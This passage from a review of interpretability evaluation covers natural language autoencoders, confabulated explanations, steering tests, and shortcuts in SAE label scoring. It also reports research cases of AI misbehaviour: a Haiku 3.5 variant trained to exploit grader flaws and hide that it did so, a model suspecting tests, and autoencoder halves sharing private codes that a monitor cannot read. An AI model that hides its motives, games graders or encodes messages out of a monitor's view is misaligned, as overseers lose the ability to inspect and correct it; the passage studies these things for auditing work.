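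| A court judgment | (0, 1) | "a football report" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| A football report | (−1, 0) | "a weather forecast" | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| A weather forecast | (0, −1) | "a recipe" | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The reconstructor that trained with this verbalizer has learned to map "a court judgment" to (1, 0). It returns all four activations exactly, so $\mathcal{L}$ is 0 and the FVE is 1. An outside reader who reads the same descriptions literally returns the activation for a court judgment when the text was a recipe. The squared error is then $1^2+1^2=2$ on every row. The average activation is (0, 0), so $V$ is 1 and the FVE is $(1-2)/1=-1$, which is worse than guessing the average.

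Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general case. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as the swap in the table. If the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

$$(AR\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ AV)=AR\circ AV$$

The round trip is unchanged, and so is every score that depends only on it. Even the highest possible FVE does not guarantee that someone reading the text learns anything true.

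This proof establishes only which pairs could exist, not which ones training tends to produce. The warm start begins from ordinary English and the penalty discourages drift, so a complete swap like the one in the table is unlikely. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that comes close. They gave an NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions, and it still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard one. Only 0.7 percent of its claims were judged plausible, against 7.6 percent for the standard NLA. The FVE scores barely reflect this tenfold gap, and even 7.6 percent is low.

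### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence must identify the activation to produce a good reconstruction, but it doesn't have to be right about what the activation does.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation with two parts: apologetic words such as "sorry" set the activation off, and the activation is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes its role. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, someone could delete the second without lowering the score. They could also replace the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed activation. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well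 enough for the police to find the right person but still be wrong about what that person did.

The distinction also applies to the back translations in the European Quality of Life Survey. The German word used for "depressed" was too strong, but it was still translated back as "depressed" because the English word was enough to identify the original question.

The argument establishes that a reconstruction score is no evidence for the descriptive part of an NLA explanation, which is usually the part an auditor cares about, though the explanation could still be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would not really disagree, since they state that nothing in their objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, and they use other tests to make their case for NLAs.

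### How often the explanations are wrong

Some claims in an explanation are about the text the model was reading, and these are easy to check. One explanation in the announcement quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. Anthropic calls such inventions confabulations. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and judge each one.

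Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were still on the right subject. For example, for a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's output included the name of a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant through training, even as the reconstructions improved.

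That rate is high. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic found most of the claims implausible. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a public NLA for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B and reported a false-claim rate of 74.7 percent. When a separate model picked the most truthful of five explanations for the same activation, the rate fell only to 68.8 percent, so unlucky sampling is not the main cause. These figures come from different NLAs and judges and are not directly comparable with Zhang and Turner's 7.6 percent, but they all suggest that a typical specific claim is likely to be wrong.

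Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time to measure how much the reconstruction worsened. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on the right subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. They conclude that the reconstructor can weakly distinguish true claims from false ones, although the trends are noisy. Šekrst and Geld instead explain the results by how close each claim is to the text's subject. True claims tend to be closest, followed by false claims on the right subject and then unrelated claims, which matches the order in the experiment. They add that if training penalized falsehood, the rate of false claims should have fallen.

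The two readings predict the same order, so the deletion results can't distinguish between them. The flat rate does favour Šekrst and Geld. Every deleted claim was about the input text, and none was about what the model was planning or deciding, so the experiment doesn't test the descriptive part of the explanation.

Anthropic's researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim made at the final token. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and put little weight on a detail that appears once. This is sensible, but the ten explanations are not independent evidence, because they come from the same verbalizer and neighbouring activations carry much of the same context. A mistake the verbalizer makes habitually could therefore recur as easily as a true claim.

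The explanations also appear to become more informative as the FVE rises. The team built five tests in which they knew what the activation should contain, such as a fact about the user that the context implied. Scores improved with training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83 to 86 percent.

### From rabbit to mouse

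Another kind of test is to change the explanation and observe what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the preceding line break already mentioned rabbits many times.

The team rewrote the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. The difference between them, $\Delta$, is a direction that ought to lead from rabbits to mice, and the team added it to the model's activation at the line break:

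$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The paper reports a success rate of roughly half. According to its appendix, even with "rabbit" gone, fewer than 80 percent of the lines ended in one of the two new words, because some became incoherent, with phrases like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstructed "mouse" version did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in the older Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

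Half is a modest success rate, but this test can catch an error that the FVE cannot. Suppose a researcher takes the recipe in the table, which the verbalizer called "a court judgment", and edits that description to say "a football report". The trained partner returns (1, 0) for the old text and (0, 1) for the new one. Their difference pushes the model towards court judgments instead of football. This would reveal the swap, because the model under study doesn't share the pair's private code. An edit about mice produced lines about mice, which is good evidence that the pair uses these words with roughly their ordinary meanings.

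Adding anything about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, an objection that a second experiment partly addresses. The prompt asked for a random odd number, while a note in the system prompt gave a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. The edit doesn't mention numbers, so the effect must come from something about the reward. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the result does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

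Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the second experiment as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice of number, but not that it must be a belief. It might equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and steering would have the same effect in all three cases. They also point out that the evidence here came entirely from the steered model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. That seems right, and it makes the steering results more valuable than the FVE.

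### Support from other methods

Anthropic checks the explanations against other evidence. In one case, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 a result of 492 for a sum whose correct answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanation suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to it. An attribution graph, which traces how SAE features influence an output, showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

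In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. This led the team to find training examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

The evidence is more indirect when there is no known answer to check the explanations against. Explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26 percent of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The rate generally fell when the team made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld grant that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But an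 activation that registered artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way, so the data don't establish that the model believes it is in a test.

An auditing game avoids this difficulty because the researchers knew the model's hidden motive in advance. They had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its training and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors without access to the training data uncovered this motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's explanations evidently contained true information about the motive that the other tools did not provide.

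Šekrst and Geld object that independent confirmation is easiest where it matters least. Researchers can confirm by steering that a model planned a rhyme, but a real model with a hidden aim would have no planted answer to check against. They recommend printing the identifying and describing parts of an explanation in separate fields, testing a sample of the describing parts by intervention, and reporting the false-claim rate for checkable claims as a minimum for the rate among uncheckable ones. Reporting that rate would take almost no work and would change how a careful reader interprets the explanation.

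### A translator and back-translator who trained together

An NLA greatly worsens the problem that Brislin saw in habitual pairings such as "amigo" and "friend". The reconstructor sees only the text, as a back-translator should, but each training step then corrects it against the original activation, so it learns to undo the verbalizer's regular mistakes. A back-translator trained this way would soon learn to render "Wahlkampf" as "campaigning", because that was the word in the English questionnaire, and comparing the two English versions would no longer reveal the error.

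Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by altering the explanations before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, lowered the FVE substantially, but those changes also remove information. Dingeto ran similar tests on the Qwen NLA with a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

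| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.70 |
| Words in random order | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The verbalizer and its trained partner clearly pass little hidden information through exact wording. But paraphrasing cannot expose a swap of meanings. Suppose the verbalizer describes the activation for a recipe as "a court judgment", and its partner has learned to turn that description back into the recipe activation. If someone rewrites the description as "a judge's ruling" or translates it into French, a partner that goes by meaning still returns the recipe activation. Catching this kind of error takes a reader who did not train with the verbalizer.

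Dingeto tried such a reader on small models trained on made-up stories, where the true content of every activation is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation described Mia at the market with a mirror, yet its reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another wrong word lowered the score, so the reconstruction depended on those particular false words. False words acted as a code in this way in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto then substituted a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The share of coded words on which the reconstruction depended fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The reconstruction still depended on true words, so the drop can't be explained by the new reconstructor being worse overall.

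Dingeto found a different weakness in the public Qwen NLA. An editing model replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with a false alternative, and only about 2 percent of the changes noticeably lowered the score. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the score evidently depends on the gist of the explanation and very little on its details.

Denamganaï tested public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B by giving each one's explanations to the other's reconstructor. Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's on Qwen's explanations, but Qwen's did somewhat worse than Gemma's on Gemma's explanations. This suggests that Gemma's explanations rely partly on conventions that only its own reconstructor learned. Both pairs were trained with the same method, so the test would miss any misleading pattern that both learned from the warm start.

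The same study measured how much the explanations tell a reader, and the results fit Šekrst and Geld's distinction closely. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and then up to eight false rivals for each, changing one or two claims. Another model read the NLA explanation and chose among the accounts. Denamganaï scored the explanation by how far it moved the reader from the result with an unrelated explanation (0 percent) towards a perfect result (100 percent):

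- When the rivals were accounts of other conversations, readers of Qwen's explanations gained 58 to 74 percent.
- When the rivals were altered versions of the true account, the judging model gained 12 percent with Qwen's explanations and about 25 percent with Gemma's.
- With the conversation itself to read, the same model gained 92 to 100 percent.

So the explanations identify the conversation fairly well but describe it poorly. The verbalizer may be only partly responsible, since a single activation near the end of a conversation need not contain every detail. In a further test, however, the explanations left out information that the activation did contain. Denamganaï used prompts with a hint. A simple statistical probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

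An independent reader therefore supplements the FVE by separating what the text conveys from conventions that the autoencoder's two halves have learned to share, a distinction survey researchers would recognise. It doesn't settle whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true, which requires testing the model itself.

### Attempts to label single features

Lin and Chanin (2026) tried the verbalizer on single SAE features instead of whole activations. They describe the results in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the blog of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model features. Each feature has a decoder direction, the column of the matrix $D$ that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Lin and Chanin put this direction, which *SAEVerbalizer* also starts from, into the verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B in place of an activation. They sometimes got a reasonable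 description that matched the texts on which the feature was most active. They call the work "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it sometimes succeeds, since the verbalizer was trained on whole activations and a lone direction is a different kind of input.

Lin and Chanin also used the NLA to score ordinary labels. The version closest to back translation gives the label to the reconstructor and compares the resulting vector with the feature's direction. It almost always produced very bad scores, and they suspect a conceptual mistake, perhaps because the two vectors lie in different regions of the space. Another version, which worked better, has the verbalizer describe the feature and then measures how similar this description is to the label. But language models are only comparing two texts here, so a high score means that the texts agree, and both could still be wrong.

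A verbalizer writes fluent English for any vector, including a random one, so a plausible description needs to be checked against a control. An informal follow-up used a fitted linear map to carry the directions of 45 Qwen features over to Gemma, and had each model's verbalizer describe them. The two descriptions of the same feature scored 0.16 to 0.21 higher in similarity than controls that used other features and random directions, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The verbalizers were therefore responding to something specific in each direction. A specific description could still be wrong, as when Gemma's verbalizer described a feature ordinarily labeled "food and recipes" as one about cooking mushrooms.

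Another informal test, on 40 Gemma features, compared labels made from the texts that activated each feature most strongly with labels made from NLA explanations of those texts. Both kinds scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. The test texts activated the features less strongly than the texts used to make the labels, and some had no visible connection with them, so the choice of test texts may partly explain the low scores.

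## Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores: passing the test without reading the label

The choice of test texts can raise a label's score as well as lower it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined how Neuronpedia builds the items for its fuzzing test, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label. A rule that ignores the label and counts the marks gets more of these items right than the language models that do the scoring.

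### How the marks give away the answer

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Chen drew 500 of the SAE's features at random. These features had 1,001 scoring runs in total, nearly all by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 25 texts, 20 on which the feature is active and five on which it is not.

The code places marks differently in the two groups. In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that text. A non-activating text has no activations to go by, so the code marks $n$ tokens at random positions. It gets $n$ by counting the active tokens in each of the run's $P$ activating texts, averaging the counts and rounding up:

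$$n=\left\lceil \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\#\{t: a_{it}>0\}\right\rceil$$

Here $a_{it}$ is the activation of token $t$ in text $i$. The count includes faintly active tokens, which the 30 percent threshold leaves unmarked. The non-activating texts therefore have more marks on average than the activating texts, 3.6 compared with 1.9.

Chen's counting rule outputs "yes, the marks fit" unless a text has exactly $n$ marks. Its balanced accuracy is 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the stored model scorers. The comparison is a little unfair to the scorers, because only the rule is given $n$.

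Chen therefore tried two rules that work without $n$. The first is to answer yes when a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in its run, and it scored 0.905. The second uses only one text at a time. It is to answer yes if the marks form a single unbroken block, and it scored 0.924. Chen chose both rules after seeing the data, which tends to inflate a rule's score, so Chen then tested them unchanged on 500 new features. They scored 0.902 and 0.913, against 0.844 for the models.

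There is less evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, for which Neuronpedia had only 27 suitable runs, covering 12 features. The rule that is given $n$ still scored well above the scorers, 0.981 to 0.794. The other two rules scored 0.837 and 0.730, neither clearly different from the scorers' result.

Neuronpedia keeps the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to rebuild the marks. A fixed version of the website's scoring code gave the same marks on all 2,030 runs in the study and reproduced the stored order of the items, which depends on $n$. The reconstruction is probably right, though nobody outside Neuronpedia can tell which version of the code the site was using.

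### The rule on six invented texts

Suppose the label is "words for bad weather" and a run has four activating texts and two others. Each word is one token, and marked words are in bold.

| Text | Active words | Marks | Feature active? | Rule that knows n | Rule without n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the **storm** warning came late | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| **rain** **sleet** **hail** **snow** all week | 4 | 4 | yes | yes | no |
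| a **blizzard** closed the road | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| **fog** drifted over the bay | 3 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| **she** paid **the** gas **bill** | 0 | 3 | no | no | yes |
| **the** jury **took** two **hours** | 0 | 3 | no | no | yes |

In the first text, "warning" is also active, but too weakly to be marked. The activating texts have 2, 4, 2 and 3 active words, an average of 2.75, so $n$ is 3. The rule that uses $n$ returns yes for every text without exactly three marks. It classifies all six texts correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 1.

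The rule without $n$ compares each text with the most heavily marked one, which here has four marks. It rejects that text and accepts the rest, for a balanced accuracy of (3/4 + 0/2)/2 = 0.375. If the run didn't include the text about sleet and hail, $n$ would still be 3 and both rules would classify every text correctly. Texts like that one are fairly uncommon in the GPT-2 data, where the largest number of marks equals $n$ in 875 of the 1,001 runs.

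None of these answers would change if the label were "French cheeses". But a model that carefully read the label "words for bad weather" would also get all six right, so a perfect score alone is no evidence that the scorer used the label.

Another shortcut is to check where the marks are. Most activating texts on Neuronpedia are 17 tokens long and have their strongest activation on the ninth token. The non-activating texts seldom have a mark there, because the code restarts its random number generator from the same point each time and so keeps choosing the same positions. Answering yes whenever the ninth token has a mark scores 0.979. Chen also built items by the rules of EleutherAI's current pipeline, which always marks the 25th token of a non-activating text. Checking that one token scores 0.978. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared pipeline settings, but such a comparison wouldn't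 reveal a shortcut present under every setting.

### Whether the scorers took the shortcut

The scorers may not have used the shortcut. They work on five items at a time, so they cannot easily compare a text with the rest of its run. Chen looked at activating texts that happened to have exactly $n$ marks. A scorer that was counting marks would reject these more often than other activating texts in the same run, and neither Gemini nor Llama did.

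There is some evidence that Gemini used position. It accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark. Such texts may be harder, but the difference for Llama on the same texts was only about 4 points and could be chance.

A more direct test is to remove the shortcut and see whether the scores fall. Chen gave each non-activating text the marks of an activating text of the same length. If the marks have the same distribution in both groups, any rule that uses only the marks should score 0.5 on average, and the counting rule fell to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, which Chen ran locally, had scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by 0.001 on the new ones.

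Google had retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen used the open model Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma's score rose by 0.028 because it rejected more of the non-activating texts once their marks looked normal. This result is less reliable because the code couldn't read the format of a quarter of Gemma's replies.

Llama evidently got its score without the marks. The near-chance scores that Paulo and colleagues found for randomly assigned labels also suggest this. But a model trained on Neuronpedia's texts might well learn a shortcut. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens would be active in those texts. Without any label, it reached 83 percent of the score it got with one.

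### What a score has to beat

Chen proposes a standard for when a score is evidence about a label. Let $S_{\mathcal G}$ be the best score that any rule in a chosen set $\mathcal G$ achieves from the construction of the items, without the label or the text. A scorer $f$ with the label $e$ has to satisfy both of these conditions:

$$\text{score}(f;e)>S_{\mathcal G}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{score}(f;\tilde e)\le S_{\mathcal G}$$

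where $\tilde e$ is a shuffled label, meaning one that belongs to a different feature. The scorer has to beat every rule in the set with the right label and fall to their level or below with a wrong one.

Neuronpedia's stored scores fail the first condition, since 0.838 is less than 0.969. But that condition seems stricter than necessary when a shuffled-label result is available. If the same scorer gets 0.84 with the right labels and 0.5 with shuffled ones on identical items, the marks can't explain the difference, because they are the same both times. The first condition matters most for scores published without a shuffled-label control.

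Chen went back to token-by-token simulation to find out whether a scorer could meet the standard. The test used 49 of the GPT-2 features and, for each feature, usually ten new 64-token stretches of web text. Half of the stretches contained an activation at a random distance from the start, and the other half were chosen at random. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

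Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right labels, and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The right label did better for 46 of the 49 features. Always predicting activity at the same position scored at most 0.015, even when Chen picked the best position afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, also did better with the right labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019).

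These labels therefore give a scorer usable but limited information about the features. Someone who knew each text's true average activation, but nothing about its individual tokens, would score 0.166. Jev beat this figure on 34 of the 49 features, but the result is not significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

Shuffling labels has a parallel in translation research, although Chen doesn't draw it. In *Evaluating Language Translations*, Sinaiko and Brislin (1973) tested whether a comprehension test could be used to distinguish good translations from bad. They had three Vietnamese translations of part of a helicopter manual. A Vietnamese linguist had already ranked the translations, and the number of errors in their back translations gave the same order. Sixty-eight Vietnamese Air Force trainees each read one version and answered the same ten questions with the text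 in front of them. The average scores were 6.1 for the best translation, 4.3 for the middle one and 2.6 for the worst.

If readers of the worst translation had also scored about 6, a 6 for the best would not have been evidence of its quality. Likewise, passing back translation or fuzzing is not evidence that a questionnaire or label is good if nobody has run the same procedure on a version they know to be bad.

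### Comparisons between features and between SAEs

Researchers often use these scores to rank features, explainers or SAEs, and a shortcut that raised every score equally would not change the rankings. Chen found no proof that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored texts had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on the new texts. The stored-text scores had a lower correlation, 0.512, with the scores of a rule that always predicts the centre token.

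The average score was higher on the stored texts, at 0.478 against 0.331. This gap was attributed to text length after a follow-up experiment varied length and centring separately. Scores were 0.084 higher on 17-token texts than on 64-token ones, while centring the activation lowered them very slightly.

The ranking test may not be sensitive enough to find a problem. Chen planted a position cue in some of the texts, and the test did not detect it in any of 200 attempts. But the cue had barely changed the ranking, so there was little to detect, and nobody knows how the test would respond to a real reordering.

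Chen also checked one published comparison, in which Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. When Llama did the scoring, removing the shortcut changed the gap between them by only 0.004. But Llama's scores didn't reproduce the published order even with the original marks. The smaller SAE scored 0.025 higher, a difference that could be chance. The marks therefore don't seem to affect this comparison, but it is still unclear which SAE has the better labels.

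### Features from random networks and random directions

A shuffled label is a wrong label for an ordinary feature. Two other groups kept the usual labelling procedure and changed the features instead.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues took the open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced their trained weights with random numbers. The resulting networks had learned nothing about language. They then trained SAEs on the networks' activations and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE.

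For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the random and trained versions overlapped. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smaller models. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the test could still detect an extreme failure.

A random network can score well because it processes the same word in much the same way each time, and an SAE can turn that regularity into a feature. One feature in an untrained Pythia responded to the word "papers", and its label accurately described how people use that word. Most features in the random models responded to only one word or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these also had accurate labels.

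This result is less damaging to labels than it may appear, because the label for "papers" is true and a test of faithfulness should give it a high score. But the score isn't evidence that the model had learned something interesting. Heap and colleagues make a similar distinction, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE. Training normally adjusts the features' decoder directions freely, but in this SAE the directions had to stay close to their random starting points. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored labels for 200 features from this SAE and 200 from an ordinary one. The average score in a detection test was 0.88 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for the ordinary one.

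"Close to random" leaves more freedom than it suggests. The rule was that a direction $d$ must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $r$. At the limit,

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

where $u$ can be any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can therefore give $d$ a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a restricted direction has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary true feature closely, which is correct, but a partial match may be enough to produce a feature with a good label.

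The restriction also applied only to the decoder, so the encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature, could still learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. This baseline is more relevant to labels because they describe what activates a feature, and the ordinary SAE did clearly better.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and they explicitly do not reject SAEs themselves. This seems fair, because an average label score of 0.90 is little evidence that a new kind of SAE is better if a heavily restricted one gets 0.88.

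### Labels that are only slightly wrong

Shuffled labels are usually so wrong that any reasonable test should reject them. Explainers often make smaller mistakes, such as writing a label that is somewhat too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked whether 18 common scoring methods respond to such errors.

The first example is an imaginary neuron that activates on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates on the first three. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

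| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score although it is too broad, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores although they are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" as the best label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the inputs from the list of those that fit the correct label, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the label were too broad. Either change should lower the score. A method passes if the score falls noticeably in both tests for more than 90 percent of neurons, both for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated ones. The percentages below are for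 real neurons.

| Scoring method | Score fell with half removed | Score fell with list doubled | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| Correlation, top and random texts | 88% | 60% | no |
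| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |

Only the first five of these passed, out of all 18. Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, often fails to notice that a label is too broad. The reason is that most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of all texts, and its label covers all of those texts plus an equal number of others. The label then wrongly accepts a share $p/(1-p)$ of the non-activating texts, so

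$$\text{balanced accuracy}=1-\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

For a feature active on one text in a thousand, this score is 0.9995, even though half the texts that fit the label don't activate the feature. F1 would be 0.67 and IoU 0.5. A run with five random non-activating texts has about a 1 in 200 chance of including at least one that exposes the error. Matching the marks, as Chen did, wouldn't help with this.

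Pearson correlation passes when the texts are a random sample of everything the model might read, but fails when half are the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and half are random, which is close to how OpenAI first scored neuron labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the methods on neurons whose function they already knew, by checking whether correct labels scored higher than incorrect ones. On a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, Pearson correlation scored 0.88 with the random sample and 0.66 with the mixed one.

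Random sampling takes a lot of work for rare features. If a feature is active on one text in a thousand, a random sample needs about 20,000 texts to include 20 that activate it, and the scorer would have to judge all 20,000 against the label. Testing the feature on a few hard counterexamples, such as other uses of "stop", takes much less work.

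## "Plural nouns": one label shared by 101 features

Hard counterexamples reveal whether a label covers too many texts, but a label can also be true of too many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand. The set has 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features share theirs with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", is shared by 101 features.

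McCann calls the problem descriptive collision. If someone reports that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature to choose a verb, a reader who has only the label can't tell which of the 101 features they mean. The average label covers 3.07 features, but this understates the problem because the largest groups contain so many of the features. By McCann's counts, the label of a randomly picked feature covers more than 20 features on average.

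McCann took 470 features from Gemma 2 2B and 277 from Pythia 70M and removed one duplicate. That should leave 746 features, but 24 of them are missing from the total. This gap is too small to change the overall findings.

### How much a label leaves open

McCann measures the ambiguity in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely features takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ features share the label $a$, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits. The average over all features is

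$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

where $F$ is the feature and $A$ its label. The label itself supplies the rest, $I(F;A)=\log_2 N-H(F\mid A)$.

Suppose there are eight features with four different labels:

| Label | Features | Share of all features | Bits still needed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| singular nouns | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
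| dates | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| street names | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

Identifying one of the eight takes 3 bits. The labels leave 1.25 of these unresolved and supply the other 1.75.

For the 722 real features, the maximum is 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits and leave 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely features. Pythia's labels provide 80.9 percent of their maximum, and Gemma's provide 61.8 percent.

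This measure rewards labels for being different, whether or not they are true. Serial numbers would resolve every bit without describing any feature. Natural language autoencoders often identify an activation while describing it wrongly, whereas "plural nouns" may describe its features correctly without identifying any one of them. A true label still helps a reader understand a feature when other features share it, so McCann is wrong to conclude that ignoring collisions inflates reported interpretability by roughly a third of the bits needed to identify a feature.

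### A corpus built around verb agreement

The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which studied how language models make verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers ran Pythia 70M on pairs of phrases such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each feature, they estimated how far the model's preference between "is" and "are" would shift if the feature's activation were replaced with its value on the other phrase. They called the features with the largest effects the "circuit" and interpreted them by hand. They also studied a classifier that predicted people's professions from biographies and relied on gender, which probably explains why "she" and "he" are among the common labels.

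The 2024 version of the project covers only Pythia. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that later work with SAEs also found agreement circuits in Gemma 2 2B, so the Gemma features probably have the same origin.

The selection therefore favoured features that respond to grammatical number, so it is not surprising that many of them got the same few labels. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels concern number, covering 307 features. Based on McCann's counts, these 13 labels account for about three quarters of the 2.85 unresolved bits, and "plural nouns" alone accounts for a third of them.

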